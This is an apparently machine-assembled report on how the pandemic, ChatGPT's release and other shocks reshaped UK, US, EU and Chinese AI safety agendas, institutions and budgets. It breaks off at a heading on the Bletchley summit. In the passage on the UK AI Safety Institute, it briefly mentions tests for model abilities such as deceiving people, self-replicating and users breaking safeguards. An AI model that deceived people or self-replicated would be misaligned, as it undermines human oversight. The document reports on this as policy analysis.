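# How external shocks have reordered government AI safety agendas and funding

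## What a government AI safety agenda is, and how shocks change agendas

AI safety policy is government work to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence, from the use of powerful models in cyberattacks to the possibility that people lose control of the systems they build. Few governments had staff or budgets for it in 2020. By 2026 the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and China had public bodies, rules or testing programmes devoted to it. Government attention and funding grew unevenly, with abrupt changes that coincided with a pandemic, the release of ChatGPT, several changes of government, two wars and a run of incidents involving AI agents.

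*Agenda-setting*, a chapter of a textbook on the European Union, defines the political agenda as the set of issues to which policymakers give serious attention. Attention does not guarantee action, but a government cannot act on an issue it ignores. Attention also does not track how serious a problem is. The textbook's example is obesity, which the EU took up in 2005 although the health effects had long been apparent.

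A government's AI safety agenda consists of the AI risks that officials give serious attention to and the safety commitments they have made. A safety commitment is a government's promise to reduce risks from AI, made through a law, an order, an institution, a budget line or an international pledge.

### Attention, law, institutions and money

Four things make an agenda visible from outside, and they do not always move together.

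Researchers usually measure attention by counting speeches, hearings and bills. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) counted entries on emerging diseases in the Congressional Record, which records what members of the US Congress say on the floor, for every quarter from 1995 to 2020, and compared the counts with the number of people falling ill. The same technique works for AI, but a rising count of AI speeches is weak evidence of a rising safety agenda, because a politician who talks about AI may not be talking about its dangers. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) collected 1,477 messages about AI that members of Congress posted on Twitter between 2017 and 2019. Of these, 413 concerned ethics, 417 innovation and 187 competition with other countries. Public attention to AI tended to come before congressional attention when the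 public was discussing AI in general or its economic side, but not when it was discussing ethics. Schiff cautions that his method provides little evidence of causation, and his data end before safety became a common way of talking about AI.

Law covers statutes, regulations and executive orders, which differ a good deal in how easily a successor can undo them. A US president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature, but repealing a statute takes a vote in both chambers of Congress.

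After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, governments set up most of the institutions that carry out their AI safety agendas. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, for dangerous abilities. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, evaluates models. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, under the EU AI Act. China spreads the work across several bodies, mainly the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online services including generative AI, and the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions that represents the country in international exchanges.

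Money is the fourth, and the easiest to misread.

### The budget ladder

Public money passes through up to five stages, and press coverage tends to report the first stage as though it were the last.

1. Announced. A minister or president names a figure in a speech or press release. This binds nobody.
2. Requested. The government puts the figure into a formal budget proposal. In the United States this is the president's annual request to Congress, which Congress is free to disregard.
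3. Authorised. A law permits a programme to exist and often sets a ceiling on its spending. In the US system this still provides no cash.
4. Appropriated. The legislature makes the money legally available. An appropriation is the first point at which an agency can count on the sum.
5. Spent. The agency signs contracts, pays salaries and awards grants. Agencies sometimes spend less than they have, because hiring is slow or because a new government freezes the programme.

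The steps in funding a government programme differ by country. The US Congress sometimes appropriates money for programmes whose authorisation has lapsed. In the UK, the Treasury sets departmental limits in a spending review and Parliament then votes the money each year, usually without a separate authorising law. The EU plans its budget over seven years, and each annual budget sets separate limits on what it may commit and what it may pay out. In China, most of these steps are hidden from outsiders, so Chinese cases have to rely more on laws and institutions.

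Most of the ways to misread a funding figure arise at the first stage, the announcement. Suppose a minister announces "up to £100 million over four years" for AI safety. "Up to" makes the figure a maximum. If £40 million comes from an existing research programme, that part has only been relabelled. If another £20 million consists of computing credits, a cloud company is providing that part and has probably valued it at its own list price. That leaves at most £40 million of new public money, or £10 million a year.

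The AI Security Institute's website lists £66 million in funding per financial year, more than £15 million in grants that it can "mobilize", and priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing equipment. The £66 million is an annual budget. The grants may overlap with that budget or include partners' contributions, and the wording doesn't make clear which. The computing equipment consists of national supercomputers that other researchers also use, and adding its value to the budget would inflate the institute's annual resources more than twentyfold. The £66 million figure may also be out of date, because the same page names Adam Beaumont as interim director, whereas Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors in November.

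### Four accounts of how agendas change

Most of this literature starts from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which describes three largely independent streams in government. The problem stream holds the conditions that officials have come to see as problems. The policy stream holds proposals that analysts and campaigners develop over years, often with no immediate prospect of success. The politics stream holds elections, party control, interest groups and the public mood. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide, so that a policy can pass. Kingdon called people who spend time and money joining the streams policy entrepreneurs.

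US crime policy in the 1960s is an example of the streams combining. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) write in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that federal involvement in crime was modest until late in that decade. The problem was rising crime and riots in many cities, and the Johnson administration already had a solution in federal grants to state and local governments. The politics was favourable too, because press coverage, congressional hearings and the share of Americans who called crime the country's most important problem all rose together. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled after inflation between 1969 and 1972. Spending kept rising after the three measures of attention stopped moving together and crime policy returned to specialists. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot tell which of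 the three measures drove the others.

Later scholars split the policy window in two. Signé (2026) reviews this work in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* and explains that an issue must pass through an agenda window and then a decision window, where vetoes and party numbers matter. Passing the first window often produces only a commitment loose enough for bargaining to change. Many AI safety pledges have passed the first window but not the second.

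Applied to AI, Kingdon's framework predicts that a shock yields a new law or body only where a proposal already existed and those in power wanted it, so the same shock should have different effects under different governments. The framework is easy to apply loosely. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied it, and they acknowledge the complaint that users share Kingdon's vocabulary but not his definitions. Anyone who looks back from a new law can find a policy window that preceded it. The claim is meaningful only if evidence from before the law passed shows that a proposal was ready and politicians wanted it.

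A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that moves a problem up the government agenda. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and defines such events more strictly than Kingdon did. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must do harm or reveal a possible harm, the harm must fall on an identifiable place or community, and the public and officials must learn of it at almost the same moment. Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which will matter. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings attract enormous attention but seldom change the law, partly because rival campaigners fill the debate with competing explanations. Much depends on whether organised groups are ready to use the event, and a single event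 is often not enough.

Some AI events fit this definition of a focusing event poorly. The release of a powerful model may be sudden and widely noticed, but the harm it points to is often in the future and not tied to a particular place. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that even COVID-19 meets the definition only in part, since it built up over weeks, struck everywhere, and officials knew about it before the public did. An election is not a focusing event, though it can end a programme overnight. The wider term "external shock" is therefore more useful. It means an event that AI safety officials did not plan and that suddenly changes what a government attends to.

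Anthony Downs was more pessimistic about what follows. In his 1972 issue-attention cycle, a problem gets little notice for some time, until an event causes alarm and enthusiasm for fixing it. People then realise what a solution would cost, and interest fades. A long period of low attention follows, with occasional revivals, and by then a newer problem has usually taken its place. But Simonpoli (2023), in a short study guide to the theory, stresses Downs's remark that problems which have been through the cycle almost always keep a higher level of attention and effort than before.

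Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested that last point in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. They coded 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982 as creations, abolitions or successions, in which a new body with a similar task replaced an old one. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Where they could compare, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. This evidence is a little weak because the data begin in 1933, which leaves only seven earlier years for areas that peaked in the 1940s. They also note that reorganisation can leave policy untouched, and that budgets are a poor measure of attention because many budget changes happen automatically, which is a good reason to track money and attention separately.

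Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones sought a single explanation for why policy stays stable for long periods and then changes suddenly. Governments, like people, can attend to only a few things at once. They leave most issues to small communities of specialists, who adjust policy slightly each year. Now and then an issue reaches presidents and parliaments, newcomers bring a different view of the problem, and each change makes further change more likely. This happened to civilian nuclear power when the public came to see it as a danger rather than as technical progress. The institutions created during such a period remain after politicians turn to other issues. Budgets follow the same pattern. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) found many small changes and occasional very large ones across Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary.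 In most countries, increases came in sharper jumps than cuts did.

| Account | Prediction for AI safety | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdon | A shock brings law only where a proposal and political will were already present | New measures with no earlier draft, or the same response everywhere |
| Birkland | Sudden, visible harm moves policy when organised groups are ready to use it | Large policy changes after slow or harmless events |
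| Downs | Attention falls once costs become clear, then settles above its old level | Attention that stays at its peak, or returns to where it began |
| Baumgartner and Jones | Rare bursts create institutions that outlast the attention | New bodies that disappear as soon as interest fades |

Downs's account differs less from Baumgartner and Jones's than it seems to. Downs was mainly describing public interest, and Baumgartner and Jones were mainly describing what officials build while that interest lasts, so both accounts could be right about AI.

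### How to compare the cases

All four accounts grew largely out of US politics, which matters because the cases here include the EU and China. In a parliamentary system such as the UK's, the governing party normally controls the legislature, so a single election can change the politics stream. Signé notes that unclear jurisdiction in the EU gives campaigners a choice of institutions to approach. China holds no competitive elections, and observers can learn little from its hearings and bills about which issues its leaders are weighing.

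For each shock, this report compares a government's commitments before and after, looking at the text, its legal force, the body responsible and the stage the funding had reached. Timing needs care because the money an agency spends in the year of a shock usually reflects a decision from the year before.

A change that follows a shock may still have another cause. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT may explain parts of the law's content but not why the law exists. Two shocks can also arrive within weeks of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. AI was improving throughout the period, and some measures would have come anyway. Companies may also drive the change. Signé cites research by Shaleen Khanal and colleagues that describes the largest technology firms as "super policy entrepreneurs", able to define the problem,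 offer the solution and lobby for it. Comparing two governments that met the same shock can help narrow down the explanations when only one of them changed course.

Whether a shock produced a commitment and whether that commitment lasted are separate questions. A durable commitment keeps its legal force, staff, money and function through a later shock, even if its name changes. The UK and US institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. In Peters and Hogwood's terms, such a change could be succession or maintenance, and the name alone doesn't show which. The November 2026 letter from AISI's directors establishes that the institute still existed under its second name, but it is not evidence about the budget or whether the staff were still doing the same work.

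Nine cases from four governments are too few for statistical analysis. They are also biased toward shocks that led to a response, because shocks that officials did not act on are harder to find and mostly missing. The cases can therefore show how particular shocks changed particular commitments, but they are a poor guide to how often a shock changes nothing.

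## The COVID-19 pandemic, 2020–2022

When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, the US federal government had been publishing AI plans for about four years, and those plans gave little space to the harms AI might cause. Schiff measured how little in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), starting from 66 documents, dated 2016 to 2020, that the White House's AI office listed online as key federal strategy. He excluded one near-duplicate and two documents that barely discussed AI, one of them a G7 science ministers' declaration on COVID-19. The remaining 63 ran to about 2,300 pages.

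Schiff tagged more than 4,100 paragraphs for the problems, solutions and focusing events they mentioned, and for whether they treated AI as a matter of innovation, geopolitics or ethics. He labelled an event "traditional" if it concerned technical advances, industry, military rivalry or expert warnings, and "transformative" if it was a protest, scandal or disaster. He weighted all documents equally so that long ones would not dominate the results.

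Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, and ten mentioned a transformative one. Nearly 96 percent of the events mentioned were traditional. Newspapers had covered self-driving car crashes and wrongful arrests that followed faulty facial recognition, but federal documents barely mentioned either. Ethics was a theme in almost every document (57, compared with 59 for innovation), but it was the leading theme in only 12, while innovation led in 40. Schiff found that officials tended to raise ethics in introductions and mission statements and then recommend research funding, better access to data and a larger technical workforce.

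Schiff coded the documents alone, so his coding cannot be checked against a second reader's. His categories also differ from AI safety as governments later used the term. He counted unreliable performance and misuse by hostile actors as traditional problems and put safety in a mixed category, so the 96 percent figure does not mean that officials ignored safety. But artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, came up fewer than 63 times in 2,300 pages, too rarely to be included in his analysis of problems. Schiff suggested that it might take an unprecedented crisis to deeply change the US attitude to innovation. The pandemic was such a crisis, though AI did not cause it.

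### The European Union's delayed law

Ursula von der Leyen promised in July 2019, before she took office as president of the European Commission, to put forward AI legislation within her first 100 days. On 19 February 2020 the Commission instead published a consultation document, its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), so the law was behind schedule before Europe's first lockdowns. The law's central idea was already in place, though. According to Agence Europe's *Public consultation on artificial intelligence extended to June 14* (2020), the Commission favoured extra obligations for the most hazardous uses of AI, with checks before sale that could include testing, certification and audits of algorithms.

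Because of the pandemic, the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 19 May to 31 May and then to 14 June. Some officials were also reconsidering the content. In March the International Institute of Communications' *EU to rethink digital strategy* (2020) summarised a Financial Times report in which EU insiders said that the search for a vaccine had shown the need for a much broader set of data than "EU data sovereignty" allowed.

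The European Commission then reordered its whole programme for the year. In a draft from about April, the Commission's *Annex I* (2020), officials noted that the main AI proposal, due in the last quarter of 2020, could slip to the first quarter of 2021, "but preferably not later". They thought the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, could slip by the same amount. The final version of 27 May, the Commission's *Adjusted Commission Work Programme 2020*, delayed the AI proposal but kept the Digital Services Act at its original date. According to the accompanying text, the Commission kept the dates of files that were essential or supported the immediate recovery, including the Digital Services Act, and put off others so that it could prepare and consult on them properly.

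The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, less than four months after the end of the original window and three weeks after the end of the revised one. The pandemic explains the first three months of the delay, and another three weeks is an ordinary slip for a large EU law. The extra time did bring in more than 1,200 replies to the consultation, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes findings from public consultation on AI*. The Commission had also not settled how strict the law should be. Its early assessment, described in eucrim's *Commission*, still covered four options, from voluntary guidance to binding requirements.

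The 2021 proposal kept the risk-based design of the White Paper. It would have banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and required providers of high-risk systems, for example in hiring or medical devices, to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added later. It would also have let national authorities protect life and health by temporarily approving a high-risk system before it had passed its checks. This clause reads like a response to the pandemic, but the drafters may have copied it from EU medical-device law, which had contained a similar exception since 2017.

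### Recovery money and supervision money

The EU's pandemic recovery fund, the Recovery and Resilience Facility, required member states to spend at least 20 percent of their allocations on digital goals. *Digital Measures under the Recovery and Resilience Facility* (Michels, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) puts the digital total at about 23 percent and, using data from November 2025, counts 676 measures worth €148.8 billion.

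Most of that sum is not AI funding. Some countries, such as Spain, set aside specific sums for AI, while others supported it only indirectly through digital public services, skills or help for businesses (Lilyanova, *Investment in artificial intelligence in the National Recovery and Resilience Plans*, 2024). No reliable total for AI exists. The European Court of Auditors found in 2024 that the Commission lacked a proper system for monitoring AI investment. In a later audit, *Support from the Recovery and Resilience Facility for the digital transition* (2025), it found that some member states had not directed the money to their main digital needs.

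In a financial statement attached to the AI Act proposal, *Annexes to COM(2021)206* (2021), the European Commission estimated that supervision under the law would need ten full-time posts at EU level. Five would be at the Commission, for meetings, reports and updates to the list of high-risk uses, and five at the European Data Protection Supervisor, which would oversee the AI that EU institutions themselves use. The estimated cost was €9.85 million up to 2027, which the Commission expected to cover entirely by moving existing staff and money rather than requesting more.

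The €148.8 billion includes broadband and online tax forms, so comparing it with the €9.85 million would be misleading. A fairer comparison uses the Commission's target, reported by the auditors, of €1 billion a year in EU funding for AI in 2021–2027. That is more than 500 times the €1.77 million a year the Commission planned for supervision from the second year on. This still overstates the gap somewhat, because national authorities were to do most of the enforcement at their own expense, companies would pay for their own checks, and part of the €1 billion paid for research on trustworthy AI. The auditors found that the EU fell €600 million short on AI because its research programme, Horizon Europe, started late in 2021.

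### The United Kingdom

The UK government responded by widening access to health data. In March 2020 the health secretary issued notices requiring NHS bodies to share confidential patient information for work on COVID-19, and renewed them until June 2022. NHS England built a central data store with the US software company Palantir, which charged £1 for the first months and won a two-year contract worth £23.5 million in December 2020. In March 2022 ministers announced up to £200 million for secure systems in which researchers could analyse NHS data. This spending protected privacy, but its purpose was to support the use of data, not to address AI risk.

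The pandemic also led to an algorithmic scandal in Britain of the kind that Schiff found missing from US documents. With exams cancelled, the regulator Ofqual used a statistical model in August 2020 to adjust teachers' predicted grades, lowering about 39 percent of A-level grades in England. Students protested, and the government abandoned the results within four days. This comes close to Birkland's strict definition of a focusing event, because the harm was sudden and its victims were easy to identify. The direct policy effect was modest. In November 2021 the Cabinet Office published an initially voluntary standard for public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use. Because the model was a fairly simple formula, officials learned more from the affair about accountability than about advanced AI.

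The UK's National AI Strategy of September 2021 stated that ministers took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously. Few governments would have written this at the time, but ministers attached no budget to it.

### The United States

Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, overriding President Trump's veto. The pandemic had little to do with the act's passage, since senators had introduced an earlier version in May 2019 and the House bill appeared on 12 March 2020, one day after the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was ready, and it became law because the defence bill had to pass.

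The act authorised, but did not appropriate, about $4.8 billion over five years for AI work at the National Science Foundation, about $1.2 billion at the Department of Energy and about $390 million at NIST. NIST's share covered the clearest safety task, developing a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which the agency published in January 2023.

Emergency health funding came far more quickly. The CARES Act of March 2020, a relief package of about $2.2 trillion, gave the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention at least $500 million to modernise public health data systems. That appropriation exceeded NIST's five-year AI authorisation. Little of it was for AI, and none was for testing the safety of AI systems.

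### China's health codes

In February 2020 the city of Hangzhou and Ant, the payments company linked to Alibaba, launched a health code for phones that sorted residents by infection risk. A green code let the holder move freely, and yellow or red meant one or two weeks of isolation. More than 200 cities adopted similar codes within weeks. Officials did not explain how the software chose a colour, and people given the wrong one had trouble appealing. New York Times reporters who examined the software in March 2020 found that it sent users' locations to a server apparently linked to the police.

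On 1 March 2022, China began enforcing some of the world's first binding rules on algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration had released a draft of the rules, which covered recommendation algorithms, in August 2021. Companies had to register influential algorithms with the state, stop charging loyal customers higher prices, and let users switch off personalised recommendations.

The evidence that health codes led to these rules is weak, although the timing suggests a link. The rules cover commercial online services, and most of their provisions address complaints about private platforms. State media had attacked news recommendation apps in 2017, before the pandemic, and in September 2020 a widely read magazine investigation described how delivery companies' algorithms pushed riders to drive dangerously. Lockdowns had made city residents more dependent on those riders, so the pandemic may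 have contributed indirectly.

In June 2022, three months after China's algorithm rules took effect, officials in Zhengzhou turned the COVID-19 health codes of 1,317 bank depositors red to stop them from protesting over frozen savings. The authorities disciplined five officials through Communist Party and administrative channels and did not use the algorithm rules. If worries about health codes had shaped those rules, one would expect the rules to cover the state's own use of algorithms.

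The Personal Information Protection Law of August 2021 shows the pandemic's influence more clearly, but in the opposite direction. It allows organisations to process personal data without consent when a public health emergency requires it. China published no budget for AI safety in these years. The nearest figure for spending on AI use is the 3.75 trillion yuan in special bonds that the central government let local governments issue in 2020. The permitted uses included "new infrastructure" such as data centres, but the published total does not separate it from roads and other building work.

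### Did the pandemic push safety aside?

The case that the pandemic reordered government AI safety agendas rests mainly on the EU timetable, because the Commission judged AI legislation less urgent than recovery measures. Funding also went overwhelmingly to using data and digital tools, and emergency powers loosened limits on health data in the UK and China. Industry groups pushed in the same direction. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), which represents technology companies, argued in its reply to the White Paper that Europe's recovery needed digital technologies more than ever.

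No safety commitment disappeared, though. The EU proposed its AI law, the US Congress gave NIST its task and the UK included long-term AI risk in its strategy. The imbalance in money and attention also predated the pandemic, as Schiff's documents show for the United States. By 2020, governments had made few safety commitments that an emergency could displace. The evidence supports at most a delay of about three months in Brussels.

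### Engineered pathogens

The opposite claim is that COVID-19 made officials take engineered diseases seriously, which later led them to test AI models for biological dangers. There are some signs of this. China adopted a Biosecurity Law in October 2020, after Xi Jinping called for faster work on it that February. The US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018, warned in its final report of March 2021 that AI could help someone engineer a pathogen to be lethal, and cited COVID-19 as evidence of how vulnerable the United States was.

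Governments were already worried about biological threats before the pandemic. The US government issued guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA in 2010, and the UK and the US both published biological security strategies in 2018. The best-known early demonstration of AI misuse in this area was run for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological arms control, not as part of pandemic policy. In March 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small US drug company reported that their model had proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours, including some known nerve agents.

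The pandemic probably made the biological risks of AI easier to explain, because ministers now knew how much harm an outbreak could do. There is less reason to think it led governments to test AI models for these risks. No government set up such tests in 2020 or 2021, when memories of the outbreak were freshest. Testing began only after chatbots could answer technical questions well.

### What happened to the preparedness money

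After COVID-19, governments provided far less for pandemic preparedness than they had asked for or than experts had said was necessary, even though the pandemic had killed millions and experts largely agreed on what to buy. AI safety in 2022 had neither a comparable disaster nor comparable agreement among experts.

| Programme | Sought | Provided |
|---|---|---|
| US preparedness plan, in the president's 2022 budget request | $88.2 billion over five years | Nothing |
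| CEPI, an international vaccine research fund, at its March 2022 summit | $3.5 billion | About $1.5 billion in pledges |
| Pandemic Fund for poorer countries, hosted by the World Bank | $10.5 billion a year in extra aid | About $2 billion in total over its first two years |
| EU4Health, the EU health programme for 2021–2027 | €9.4 billion | €5.1 billion, less a €1 billion cut in 2024 |

Pandemic funding began to decline before the emergency ended. In March 2022, when COVID-19 was still killing more than a thousand Americans a day, House leaders dropped $15.6 billion in pandemic money from a spending bill after a dispute over how to pay for it. EU leaders had already cut the proposed budget for EU4Health from €9.4 billion to €1.7 billion in July 2020, though the European Parliament won back part of the difference. They cut the programme again in 2024 to find money for Ukraine.

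Some pandemic funding lasted. The Biden administration moved $5 billion of unspent relief funds into new vaccines in 2023, and the EU kept the health emergency authority it had created in 2021. Routine budgets fared worse. The main US grant that helps state and local health departments prepare for emergencies stood at about $940 million in 2002, after the September 11 and anthrax attacks, and had shrunk to $675 million by 2020. Congress raised it to $735 million by 2023, but that 9 percent increase was smaller than the roughly 18 percent rise in prices over the same three years, so the grant bought less than it had before the pandemic.

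## The release of ChatGPT and the year 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on 30 November 2022. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) cites an estimate of 100 million monthly users by January 2023. ChatGPT affected politics by showing ministers and voters how much a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, could already do, rather than by causing sudden harm as COVID-19 did.

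OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. On 30 May several hundred researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These events make it hard to credit ChatGPT alone for what governments did that summer and autumn.

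### How much attention rose

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, counted 2,175 mentions of AI in national legislative proceedings in 2023, up from 1,247 in 2022. Members of the US Congress introduced 181 bills concerning AI, up from 88. BSA, a software trade association, counted 191 AI bills introduced by state legislators by September 2023. *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) puts the number of state bills introduced in 2024 at nearly 700.

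Mentions of AI in legislatures had been rising since 2016, so some of the increase would probably have come without ChatGPT. Bills are easy to introduce and, like speeches, need not be about AI's dangers. Congress passed no law on frontier models in 2023. The counts also leave out decisions that governments made outside legislatures, including most of the important ones that year. Britain passed no AI law, but its ministers set up the best-funded safety body of the year. President Biden acted by executive order, and in China, agencies wrote the rules.

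### China: rules before and after

On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other agencies adopted rules on "deep synthesis", their term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. The rules, which took effect on 10 January 2023, required providers to verify users' identities and label synthetic content that could mislead the public.

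These rules already covered question-and-answer dialogue, and the later rules on generative AI refer providers to them for labelling. Neuillé therefore goes too far in treating them as a striking case of regulation that became obsolete almost at once. However, the rules had little about training data or the accuracy of a model's answers, and both became urgent once Chinese companies began launching their own chatbots.

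The Cyberspace Administration published a draft on generative AI on 11 April 2023. It and six other agencies issued the final Interim Measures on 13 July, effective 15 August.

| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public | The same, but excluding research and internal use with no public service |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve its accuracy |
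| Security assessment | Every provider, before launch | Only services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Prohibited output | Providers must retrain the model within three months | Providers must remove it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan | Penalties under existing laws |

Criticism of the draft from Chinese companies and academics probably contributed to the softening, as did the addition in July of the economic planning commission and the science ministry, which are responsible for growth. In practice the relief was smaller than the text suggests, because almost any popular chatbot could shape public opinion. Baidu and several other companies opened chatbots to the general public on 31 August, after officials cleared them.

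China therefore became the first of the four governments to make pre-deployment testing compulsory for public chatbots. Its tests had a different purpose from those that British and American officials were planning. A February 2024 technical standard called for companies to test their models on at least 1,000 questions and reach a pass rate of 90 percent. Its list of risks began with content that violates "core socialist values" and included discrimination and privacy. Most of these risks concern what a chatbot says to its users, and helping someone build a weapon or escaping human control was not a central concern.

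### General-purpose models enter the AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use, so a model with thousands of possible uses had no obvious place in it. According to Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, the Future of Life Institute and others pointed this out in the August 2021 consultation. Uuk works for the institute and lobbied for these rules, so he has an interest in showing the warnings came early, but the official record supports his dates. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of national governments, suggested that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. France took the idea further in 2022.

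The Council of the EU agreed its position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. The text applied some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones, but left the Commission to work out how in a later implementing act. National ambassadors had cleared the text on 18 November, so it already covered general-purpose AI when ChatGPT came out, and the release changed how much the law would require of those systems.

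The European Parliament went much further on 14 June 2023, when it adopted its own text by 499 votes to 28. Under that text, providers of what it called foundation models would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test their models during development and register them in an EU database. Gstrein and colleagues describe the text as the first draft to take full account of developments in general-purpose AI.

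Negotiators from the Parliament, Council and Commission then tried to merge the texts. By autumn they were converging on a graduated scheme with stricter requirements for more powerful models (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023, *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*). In November France, Germany and Italy rejected it and called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (Euronews, 2024). France and Germany each had a young company that hoped to compete with American firms, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral.

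The final talks began on 6 December 2023. Negotiators settled the rules on foundation models within the first 22 hours, and the rest of the law on 8 December. Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach had prevailed, which is mostly right. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

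The three governments got part of what they wanted. The strictest duties fell on a few models, whereas the Parliament had wanted risk management for every foundation model, and companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Unlike the code in the November proposal, this one is backed by a binding law, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

Enforcing the new rules required staff. In 2021 the Commission had planned on five posts of its own to supervise the whole law. It created the AI Office in January 2024 with a planned staff of about 140, and by July 2026 the office employed more than 125 people, according to Uuk. These numbers are not directly comparable with the five posts, because the office also promotes European AI and inherited many staff from an existing directorate. Even so, a specialist unit now supervised powerful models full-time, which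 nobody had budgeted for in 2021.

### The United Kingdom: from white paper to institute

On 29 March 2023 the UK government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Existing regulators would apply five general principles, with no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* described specific action on foundation models as "premature". It also proposed a central unit to monitor unlikely but severe risks, including existential risk from artificial general intelligence, and suggested compulsory reporting for models above a certain size.

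Less than four weeks later, ministers announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. They modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and it would likewise report directly to the prime minister. Although the pandemic had given ministers little reason to fund AI safety, it had left them with a template for setting up a new body quickly.

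The taskforce began mainly as an industrial project. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go on "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", to give the country its own capability and speed up adoption. The government presented safety as a way to win public trust. On 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and on 7 June he announced a global summit on AI safety. By 18 June, when ministers made the technology investor Ian Hogarth the taskforce's chair, its priority for the coming months was safety research. Hogarth had published a widely read essay in April warning against a race to "God-like AI".

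In October Sunak described the same £100 million as "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". This was relabelling, since part of the taskforce's original purpose was unrelated to safety. When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, its other work on public services and national capability stayed with the technology department.

The UK government's founding document for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission of minimising "surprise" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would evaluate models, do its own safety research and share information. Its early tests would cover misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons; harm to society; how easily users could break models' safeguards; and model abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving people or self-replicating. The institute was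 not a regulator, could not stop a release and would not certify any model as safe. It had no legal right to test models and depended on the access that companies had promised the taskforce.

Ministers pledged to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until 2030, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. This was a conditional announcement, so a later government could shrink the institute without repealing any law.

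Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, argues that the UK changed its approach to governing AI because policymakers perceived a crisis and framed it as a threat to humanity. Events from March to November support her argument on funding and institutions, but less so on law, because Sunak said in his October speech that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", which was also the government's position in March. The crisis made ministers act on extreme risks that the 2021 strategy and the white paper had already acknowledged. Cheung also warns, in a 2024 essay, that attention to extinction can push aside more ordinary harms, such as the effect of generated text on journalism and public debate.

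A proposal for a body of this kind also existed before the crisis. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI systems. This is the kind of evidence Kingdon's framework requires.

### The Bletchley summit

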